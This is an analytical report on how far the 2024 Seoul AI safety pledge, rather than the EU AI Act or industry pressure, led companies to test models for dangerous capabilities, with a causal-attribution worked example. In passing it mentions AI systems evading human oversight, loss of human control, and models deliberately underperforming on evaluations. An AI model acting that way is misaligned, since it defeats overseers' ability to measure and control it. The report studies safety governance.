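# How much did the Seoul AI safety pledge, rather than EU law or industry pressure, cause companies to test for dangerous capabilities?

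## What did companies promise at Seoul, and what happened next?

Sixteen AI companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to assess its most advanced models for severe risks and to publish, by the next summit, a document explaining how it would do so. Four more companies joined later.

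Several other forces were pushing AI developers toward safety testing at the time. The European Union was bringing in its AI Act, the US government had set up an institute to test models, the largest developers had founded an industry body to share safety practices, and customers and investors had their own reasons to want safe products. Many of the companies that signed the Seoul pledge now test their models for dangerous abilities. It is harder to tell how much of that testing the pledge caused than whether the companies kept their word, because a company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway.

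### Capability tests and safety frameworks

A capability test measures whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes several that the developer Anthropic ran on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (METR is a non-profit that researches the safety of advanced models.) In one kind, an uplift trial, the tester measures how much further novices get on a dangerous task with the model than without it. If they do no better with the model, the developer has some evidence that it does not yet increase the danger. Anthropic also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions.

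A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will test for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. It runs capability tests to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, stress that the developer makes its commitment before it knows what the model can do.

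METR proposed the idea of these frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and the first company published one that September. The UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), therefore called for frameworks only from companies that had not already produced one.

### What the text contains, and what it lacks

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces all eight numbered paragraphs of the pledge in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the first paragraph, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, but before and during training only "as appropriate". An assessment should cover the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work.

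Each company also agrees to set a threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it chose that threshold, and to monitor how close its models are to reaching it. It must also describe what it will do when a model reaches the threshold. In the extreme case, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. The pledge's remaining paragraphs cover investment in the ability to do this work, responsibility inside the company, and openness towards outsiders.

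The companies promised to publish the framework by the next summit, in France, and this was the only firm deadline in the pledge. The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, the date that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) treats as the deadline.

Besides its numbered paragraphs, the pledge lists existing good practices that the companies affirmed. One is internal and external red-teaming "for severe and novel threats", in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. That item is as close as the pledge comes to requiring a capability test.

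The Seoul pledge names no test that a company must run, and it does not define "severe risks". Examples appear in a separate statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed at the same summit. Freshfields, a law firm, picks out two: helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and an AI system's ability to evade human oversight. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, but also by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by where the model is deployed. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a signatory could set the threshold so that the answer hardly depends on a capability test.

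The pledge also does not require companies to publish test results. The companies promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations in general terms and to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. A company could keep these promises without ever releasing a test score or describing its test method.

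Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies keep the pledge. Signatories need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their compliance. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from the time of the summit, welcomed the pledge as close to the best available but expressed doubt that many people read such frameworks closely or checked whether companies followed them.

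The pledge also carries no penalty for companies that break it. For *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry about mandatory rules, and the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in the article, three of them had yet to give the UK's institute that access. Even before Seoul, then, a company's signature on a voluntary agreement was weak evidence that testing would follow.

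The commitments also apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A smaller signatory whose models trail the leading ones could argue that it does not yet have to assess them.

The pledge was specific about publishing a framework by a set date but vague about tests. From the wording alone, one would expect its largest effect to be on the publication of frameworks.

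### Who signed, and who published

The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only one change since the announcement. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit deadline, the government added more organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

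The table sets the twenty signatories against the list that METR keeps in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025.

| METR's list, December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Document of another kind | IBM, Samsung Electronics | – |
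| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Twelve of the twenty companies had published frameworks for severe risks, and six had published nothing. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document was about AI that runs on its devices. METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, from a month after the deadline, already counted twelve companies, so the total did not grow during the rest of that year.

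Whether twelve is a good result depends on the standard used. METR counts published documents, and it is not a neutral observer because it introduced the concept and offered to help companies with drafting. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard nine days after the deadline and found that most of the original sixteen companies had not met every part of the promise. Those that fell short included Meta and xAI, which are both among METR's twelve.

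The best later evidence covers only some of the signatories. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine developers, draws on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine signed the Seoul pledge, and five of those had a framework. Mistral and Z.ai still had none. For the other signatories on METR's list without a framework, no newer tally appears to be public. Any new framework would also be harder to credit to Seoul, because California law has required large frontier developers to have one since January 2026, as Zhang and colleagues note.

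The twelve documents also differ in how much testing they entail. METR finds capability thresholds in all but Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's. Nine contain commitments on when or how often the company will evaluate its models. Only seven contain an intention to test hard enough to bring out everything the model can do, which matters because a less thorough test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are mostly not the sort of harms that the ministers gave as examples at Seoul.

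Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was below 20%. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median. These scores apply to the documents and don't directly measure how much testing the companies do.

### Four outcomes that the pledge might have changed

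Publishing a safety framework, running capability tests, reporting the results, and acting on them are separate actions, and a company can do any one of them without the others. Discussions of the pledge tend to treat them as one.

xAI, for instance, has a framework. Yet the Future of Life Institute reports large gaps in its capability tests, with no data at all on whether its models can automate AI research, and no procedure that links a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. The institute's experts gave the company a D- for risk assessment, a category that covers tests a company has actually carried out and leaves aside what it says it will do.

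Mistral is nearly the reverse case. It had no framework in June 2026 and received an F for risk assessment. The company objected that the method penalises developers who let anyone download their models, and said that it complies with the EU's AI Act, according to Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. In October 2026 it announced a new model, Mistral Large 4. CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model* reports that some cybersecurity experts and state authorities would get a version with fewer safety barriers to test its capabilities before the full public release on 27 October.

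Mistral had also released a result. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* gives the company's own score of 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Calling this compliance with the Seoul pledge would be generous, because Mistral's announcement presented cybersecurity as one of the business tasks at which the model excels. Mistral also opened a public preview the same day, so the outside testing ran alongside the first public use. Still, the model was tested for hacking ability and the score was published, which a count of frameworks would have missed.

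Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all signed the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. The Future of Life Institute reports that all four have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if they approach a red line, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The same four companies have the highest overall grades in the institute's index.

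The main question about the Seoul pledge's effect is whether it led companies to run tests and report the results. Published frameworks are easiest to count, but a company can write one without testing anything. How a company responds to a worrying result depends on what the test found and how close its rivals are, and a promise made in 2024 may have little influence on either.

However, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has started testing or only started reporting its tests, because they learn of most tests only when the company chooses to describe them. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A developer that had tested privately for years and first wrote about it in 2025 would look much like one that ran its first test that year. If the pledge led the first developer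 to write about its tests, it caused the reporting but not the testing.

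## What would it mean to say that the pledge caused the testing?

Even if outsiders could see every capability test a company ran, they could not tell from the tests alone whether the Seoul pledge caused the testing. They would also need to know what the company would have done without the pledge. "The effect of the pledge" can refer to several different quantities, which can differ by a factor of three for the same company.

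### One company, two histories

The philosopher David Lewis described a cause as "something that makes a difference", compared with what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) follows the debate that he started in 1973. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the version that statisticians use. For one company, let Y be 1 if it runs capability tests by some chosen date and 0 if it does not. The counterfactual effect of the pledge on that company is

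Y(pledge) − Y(no pledge)

The effect is 1 if the company tests with the pledge but would not have tested without it. It is 0 if the company would have tested anyway or doesn't test in either case. It could be −1 if a company published a framework to satisfy the pledge and then felt free to skip tests it would otherwise have run.

Nobody can observe the same company both with and without the pledge, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. Because the pledge exists, we can't observe how much testing any AI developer, including those that never signed, would have done without it (Y(no pledge)).

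The answer also depends on what "no pledge" means, because, as Holland points out, an effect is always relative to some alternative. We could suppose that one company declined to sign while its competitors went ahead, or that no company promised anything at Seoul. These can give different answers, since a company that did not sign may start testing because its rivals have. To judge the pledge as a whole, we need the second comparison. Lewis's usual method is to keep history as it was until just before the event, remove the event, and work out what would have followed. The world without the pledge therefore still contains the Bletchley Park agreement and the first safety framework, both from 2023.

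Holland describes two ways to estimate what would have happened without the supposed cause. One is to assume that the thing under study is stable and use its earlier behaviour as the estimate. That is reasonable for a light switch, but a much bolder assumption for an AI developer in 2024, whose models and legal duties were changing from year to year. The other is to compare different groups, here the average signatory and the average non-signatory, which works only if the two groups would have behaved alike without the pledge.

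### Self-selection and confounders

Companies chose whether to sign the pledge, and promising to test requires little change from a company that already tests its models. This self-selection can make a pledge with little effect appear to have a large one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16 of 20 signatories run capability tests, compared with 6 of 20 companies that did not sign, a gap of 50 percentage points. If 14 of the signatories would have tested without the pledge, then the pledge caused only two companies to test, which accounts for 10 of the 50 points. The other 40 points would have existed without the pledge, because the companies that chose to sign were already more likely to test.

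The influences behind such a gap are confounders. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) describes confounding in epidemiology as the result of a common cause, which leads to both the exposure and the disease. Here, signing corresponds to the exposure and testing to the disease. A large safety team could be a common cause of both. So could a model close to the frontier, because governments then have a reason to invite the developer and the developer has something worth testing. A researcher can allow for confounders that she can measure, such as a company's size, but an executive's private worry about biological weapons is harder to measure.

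### When several causes are each enough

Overdetermination can produce the opposite error by hiding a real cause. It occurs when several causes were each enough to produce the result, so removing any one of them changes nothing. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Without either man, the world would still have had calculus from the other. Each man's counterfactual effect is therefore zero, although together they were responsible for the invention.

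The Seoul pledge and EU law might each have been enough on its own to make a company test. Philosophers have not settled what to say about such cases. According to Hitchcock (2007), many authors take them to show that an effect need not depend on its cause, and he finds none of the proposed solutions entirely satisfactory. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about these cases and that the cases are poor tests of a theory of causation.

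Judgements about causation are firmer when one cause takes effect before another can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, a company might start testing to keep its Seoul promise a few months before a law would have forced it to run the same tests. In ordinary speech, the pledge caused the testing, even though the company would have been testing by the end of the year without it.

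Lewis later proposed a finer comparison, which asks whether changing the details of the cause would have changed when or how the effect occurred. If a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", the soldiers advance because of the major, since they would have followed a different order from him but not from the sergeant. Similarly, one could ask whether companies would have tested for other dangers if the Seoul text had been about other dangers. But the text names no particular test, so few of its details could have had a recognisable effect on the testing.

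Gatto and Campbell warn that a true cause of disease can appear to have no effect when another cause would have produced the disease anyway. For the same reason, even if companies would have tested without the pledge, they did not necessarily ignore it.

### A worked example with three pressures

Pressure on a company may or may not change what it does, so it is more natural to speak of chances than of certainties. Lewis extended his account to cover chances, counting an event as a cause if the result would have been much less likely without it.

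Suppose an imaginary company is under three pressures. The Seoul pledge would lead it to test with probability 0.3, EU law with probability 0.5, and industry pressure (customers, investors and competitors together) with probability 0.4. The example assumes that the three work independently, and all the probabilities are invented.

The company skips testing only if all three pressures fail. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21, so the chance that it tests is 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. Without the Seoul pledge, only the other two pressures have to fail. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the chance that the company tests is 0.70. The pledge therefore raises the chance of testing by 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09.

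Out of 100 such companies, one would expect 79 to test. The pledge would have been enough to make 30 of them test. But for 21 of those 30, EU law or industry pressure would also have been enough, so nine test only because of the pledge.

The figure of 0.09 comes from adding Seoul last, when the other two pressures are already in place. If one starts from a world with no pressure at all and adds Seoul first, it raises the chance of testing from 0 to 0.30. There are six possible orders in which to add the three pressures:

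| Order | Chance before Seoul | Chance after Seoul | Seoul's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, EU, industry | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Seoul, industry, EU | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| EU, Seoul, industry | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Industry, Seoul, EU | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| EU, industry, Seoul | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Industry, EU, Seoul | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

The six credits add up to 1.11, so their average is 1.11 ÷ 6 = 0.185. This average over all orders is the Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. Epidemiologists use a closely related method. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) calculates how much of a disease would disappear if its risk factors were removed one after another, then averages over the possible orders.

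The three results answer different questions. Without the pledge, but with everything else unchanged, testing would have been lower by 0.09. The pledge alone, without the other pressures, would have produced a testing level of 0.30. If the whole 0.79 must be divided among the three pressures, a fair share for Seoul is 0.185.

A "fair" division of credit here is one with the properties that Sempere lists as singling out the Shapley value. These include that the portions add up to the total, that equal contributors get equal credit, and that a contributor who never makes a difference gets none. By the same method, EU law gets 0.345 and industry pressure 0.26, which together with the pledge's portion add up to the total of 0.79.

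With the other two methods, the credits don't add up to 0.79, the total chance of testing. Counting each pressure first gives credits of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, which add up to 1.20. Counting each last gives 0.09, 0.21 and 0.14, which add up to 0.44. The missing 0.35 is the chance that at least two pressures were each enough to cause testing, in which case removing any one of them would change nothing.

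Totals above 100% are familiar in medicine. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use hypothetical cancer rates for people who both smoke and drink. Without the smoking, 75% of their cases would not occur, and without the drinking, 67% would not. Many cases need both causes and so count towards both percentages, and Rothman and Greenland note that such shares can add up to any amount. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites real estimates for deaths from oesophageal cancer in which the shares of five risk factors add up to 115.8%.

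The result in the example depends heavily on the assumption that the pressures work independently. They may not, since a company with cautious leadership may respond to all three and a careless one to none. If every company that would respond to the pledge would also respond to EU law, the pledge adds nothing. If none of those companies would respond to anything else, it adds the full 0.30. The three starting probabilities are the same in both cases, so knowing exactly how strong each pressure is would not be enough to work out the pledge's effect.

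### Timing, later laws and expectations

The calculation also treats testing as something a company either does or doesn't do, and the other pressures as fixed, so it leaves out three kinds of effect.

An acceleration effect occurs when the pledge brings forward a test that would have happened anyway. Suppose a company first tested in February 2025 because of the pledge and would otherwise have started in August. The pledge then adds one to the number of companies that had tested by March 2025, but nothing to the number that had tested by the end of the year. Whether to call the pledge a cause of the testing is partly a matter of definition. Rothman and Greenland would, because they count something as a cause if the event would have happened later, or not at all, without it. On the other side, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett described December rain that delays a forest fire from January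 to February. He argued that common sense treats the rain as a cause of the delay but not of the fire.

Reporting how many months earlier the testing began is more informative. Greenland and Robins make a similar recommendation for diseases, where the effect on the date of onset may be at least as relevant as any share of cases when timing matters. Six months can be a long time in AI development. If the company released two models between February and August, the pledge caused both to receive tests they would otherwise have missed.

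The pledge affects testing indirectly if it changes one of the other pressures on companies. Ferguson and colleagues give a medical example in which a better diet may prevent strokes both directly and by lowering blood pressure. A calculation of how many strokes a better diet would prevent will be wrong if it assumes that blood pressure stays the same. Similarly, if officials drew on the Seoul text when they wrote later rules, those rules would have been different without the pledge.

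Suppose that without Seoul the EU's pressure would have been 0.4 instead of 0.5. The chance of testing would then have been 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the pledge's total effect is 0.79 − 0.64 = 0.15. The direct effect is 0.09, and the other 0.06 comes through the law. The indirect effect could also be negative, because companies might point to a voluntary pledge as a reason not to regulate them, and lawmakers might agree. If the EU's pressure would have been 0.65 without Seoul, the chance of testing would have been 0.79 with or without the pledge, and the pledge's total effect would be zero.

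The third kind is interaction, where the pledge works only in combination with something else. Companies may have taken the pledge seriously because they expected binding law to follow and wanted to be ready for it, or hoped to influence it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, and said that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". This shows that some people saw the pledge as a step towards law from the beginning, but it isn't evidence about the companies' motives, because Bengio was saying what ought to happen.

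Suppose that neither the pledge alone nor the prospect of law alone would lead a company to test early, but that both together would lead it to do so with probability 0.4. Removing either one lowers the probability by 0.4, so the entire effect could be attributed to either. The pledge gets no credit if we count it before the prospect of law and full credit if we count it after, whereas in the earlier example it got more credit when counted first.

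Rothman and Greenland discuss a real case of this type. Chickens develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible breed, varies the feed, and concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Both farmers observed correctly, and there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and corn. Researchers could disagree about Seoul in the same way. Those who studied only companies that expected strict law, some of which had signed, would credit the pledge, while those who studied only signatories, some of which expected strict law, would credit the law.

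### Which figure a decision needs

In the three-pressure example, Seoul's share of the testing is 11%, 23% or 38%, depending on whether one divides 0.09, 0.185 or 0.30 by 0.79. More data would not decide between them, because the facts are not in dispute. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, endorses an older argument that it is meaningless to split causation into portions when several causes act together to produce an outcome. That is a little too strong for the Shapley value, which has a clear meaning as a rule for sharing credit, but the rule still leaves some arbitrary choices, such as how to count the contributors. Treating EU law and industry pressure as one contributor raises Seoul's Shapley value from 0.185 to 0.195. The change is much larger in Sempere's invented vaccination campaign, where a charity's credit falls from 250,000 people to about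 45,000 when he counts the government as ten necessary agencies instead of one.

Levine's more practical advice is to ask what a specific, available intervention would change. A government deciding whether to seek another pledge should therefore use the figure for the pledge counted last, which is how much testing a new pledge would add to what laws, customers and competitors will bring about anyway. That figure should include any indirect effect on later law, and the months gained. Using the Shapley value for this would be a mistake. If the government could instead put the same effort into a measure that adds 0.12 and overlaps with nothing else, that measure's Shapley value would also be 0.12. The pledge would look better at 0.185, although it would add only 0.09.

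Sempere would reply that people who each pursue their own counterfactual effect can end up worse off together. He imagines two donors who can jointly fund one project worth 15 units or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. If each expects the other to join the shared project, each can claim all 15 units by joining too, so together they produce 15 units instead of 20. This is a good reason for governments to coordinate policies they are still planning. It is a weaker reason when one of the pressures is a law that will stay in place whatever the government decides.

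The 0.30 figure is closer to what a government needs if the companies it has in mind face little other pressure. But if the Seoul pledge worked only because companies expected law, a copy of it would do nothing where they expect none. A new pledge may also have a different effect from the last one. California law now requires safety frameworks from large developers, so a second promise to publish one would probably add less than the first.

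A funder that wants to reward the people who worked on the Seoul pledge alongside others could reasonably use the Shapley value. A funder deciding whether to pay for a campaign for a new pledge needs the same forward-looking figure as the government, multiplied by how much its money would raise the chance of a pledge. If governments are going to ask for one anyway, that increase is close to zero, however well the pledge would work.

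## How did the EU AI Act push developers to test, and did Seoul shape it?

Unlike the Seoul pledge, the European Union's AI Act makes testing a legal duty, backed by fines. How much testing the Act could explain depends on which companies it covers, what it requires of them and when they could anticipate it. The pledge might also deserve credit for part of the Act's influence, if the people who wrote the detailed rules drew on the companies' Seoul commitments.

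### Who has to test

Article 55 of the Act covers companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These models can do a wide range of tasks and are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing, also called red-teaming. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

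As Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the duties apply to any developer, wherever it is based, that deploys a model in the EU after using at least 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can waive the duties or extend them to smaller models.

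The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code expected these duties to apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Seoul pledge has twenty signatories, so by that estimate at least five have no such duty. The experts also warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. By May 2026 it covered about eighteen, according to Epoch AI figures in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

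### What the EU code adds

Article 55 does not name specific tests. The EU code gives the detail, and a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test.

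Each signatory must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation of people. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for every risk the signatory identifies. The signatory can choose among methods such as question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials, but some testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour.

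Appendix 3.1 sets the quality standard for testing. Results must be accurate within the test, a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it, and reproducible by other researchers. Testers must try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as people who might misuse the model would, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need relevant expertise and enough time, which the code puts at 20 business days or more for most risks.

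Independent evaluators must also test the model. A company can skip this step if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe. The second exception is broad at first, because a model released before the code was published can count as safe unless there are reasonable grounds to think otherwise. A new model that scores no higher than that older one and raises no new danger may not need an outside test.

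Measure 4.1 of the code closes a gap in the Seoul pledge, which let a company choose a threshold that hardly depended on a capability test. The measure requires a company to set measurable capability tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one tier above what its model has reached. The company can add other criteria, such as risk estimates, but cannot use them in place of capability tiers. It would struggle to tell which tier its model was in without a capability test. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead with the model.

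The company must complete a full assessment before it releases the model. It then sends the AI Office all relevant results, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The public may see much less, because the company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code is therefore strictest about testing and reporting to a regulator, while the pledge set a firm deadline only for a public document. If both worked exactly as written, Seoul would deserve credit for many of the published frameworks and the EU for most of the rigorous testing.

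A company that breaks the Act's rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million.

### When companies could see the duty coming

A company may start testing before a law requires it, so the date the company could first expect the requirement matters as well as the date the requirement began.

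Companies could have expected EU rules for frontier AI from autumn 2023. According to CSIS, EU negotiators were working on them around the time of President Biden's executive order on AI, which came out close to the Bletchley Park summit. The EU enacted the Act in June 2024, a few weeks after Seoul, and it entered into force on 1 August. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives May 2025 as the deadline for the code of practice and 2 August 2025 as the start date for the duties.

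The duty became clearer over the next year. The AI Office opened the drafting of the Code of Practice on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants and held a workshop with model providers on 23 October, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, was "light in detail", according to the text that the European Commission released. But it already covered safety frameworks and "best-in-class evaluation practices", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

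The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still gave May as the date for the final version, which did not appear until 10 July.

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for newly released models. The Commission could not enforce them by demanding information, requiring access to a model or ordering a recall until 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

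A company that wrote its first framework between the Seoul summit and the Paris deadline in February 2025 therefore had reason to expect an EU testing duty. If it wrote the framework in the last few weeks before the deadline, it could also have read two drafts of the code. A framework from that period could be a response to the pledge, the coming law or both.

However, anticipation of the Act can explain only part of the early testing. In early 2025 nobody knew exactly which tests the EU would accept, and a model released then would face no enforcement for more than two years. A more practical reason to start early was that qualified evaluators are hard to find. The code suggests that evaluators should have qualifications such as a doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field, and a company without such a team could not build one in a few weeks.

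The law is a more plausible influence on later versions of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares the code with Meta's framework dated 14 July 2025, four days after the final code came out, and xAI's dated 20 August. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had already revised theirs in the spring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies in the *International AI Safety Report* that published or updated a framework during 2025, so a revision that summer was not unusual.

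### Who signed the code, and what happens to a company that refuses

Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the safety and security chapter. The article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a weaker source because it is copied from Wikipedia, adds Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. It also lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. This doesn't affect xAI's testing commitments, because all the rules on testing are in that chapter.

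Meta declined to sign the code but remains under Article 55, which requires companies outside the code to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, expect such a company to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code and identifying the gaps. The company may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Meta must therefore still test, and although it can choose other methods, they will probably be judged against the code.

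All eight of these companies had signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024. The law and the pledge therefore apply to the same companies, at least among the best-known developers, so a simple comparison of the code's signatories with the pledge's would reveal little.

### Later laws in American states

Three American states have since added legal pressure. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. CSIS says the law takes effect in January 2027, but Kodama and Chen already treated it as binding in January 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold.

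SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they assess whether a model has reached them, but it prescribes no tests. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a company must run the tests it has promised but faces little risk of a fine if it has promised little. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every quarter, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

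New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to California's law, except that it requires a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois went further in SB 315, which CSIS lists as recently approved in an analysis that runs to June 2026. It requires evaluation by an outside party, which California and New York both considered and then dropped, and sets reporting deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours.

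All three laws came too late to explain the frameworks that companies published by February 2025, but an earlier California bill, SB 1047, could have influenced them. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol, assess risks, and be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. For the first four months after Seoul, developers had reason to think that California might soon impose binding rules, and some may have started preparing.

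### Did the pledge shape these laws?

If lawmakers drew on the Seoul pledge, it would also have indirectly caused some of the testing that the law brought about. The pledge could hardly have influenced the AI Act itself, because negotiators had been working on its rules for frontier models since 2023 and the EU enacted it within weeks of the summit. Companies would have had a legal duty to evaluate their models even without the pledge.

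The Seoul pledge had a better chance of shaping the code, because drafting began four months after the summit and the Act required drafters to take "international approaches" into account. Alignment with those approaches was one of the first draft's six guiding principles, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists international approaches among several influences, alongside industry best practice and the experience of model providers. That list cites the EU's disinformation code as an example of an earlier code but gives no example of an international approach.

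Neither the final safety and security chapter nor the statement its chairs published with it mentions Seoul or the pledge. The chapter does refer to other outside work, including the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and a report on model security by the research organisation RAND, so the omission is mild evidence against direct borrowing from the pledge. The evidence is only mild because legal texts often leave out their political sources, and the phrase "international approaches" could easily include the pledge.

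The texts themselves have a good deal in common.

| | Seoul pledge (May 2024) | EU code (July 2025) | California's SB 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish by the next summit | Send to the AI Office in full; publish a summary where necessary | Publish on the company's website |
| Thresholds | The point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
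| Testing | Assess risks; no named tests | State-of-the-art evaluations, usually with outside evaluators | Describe the company's approach; no named tests |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable | Follow the company's own framework |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

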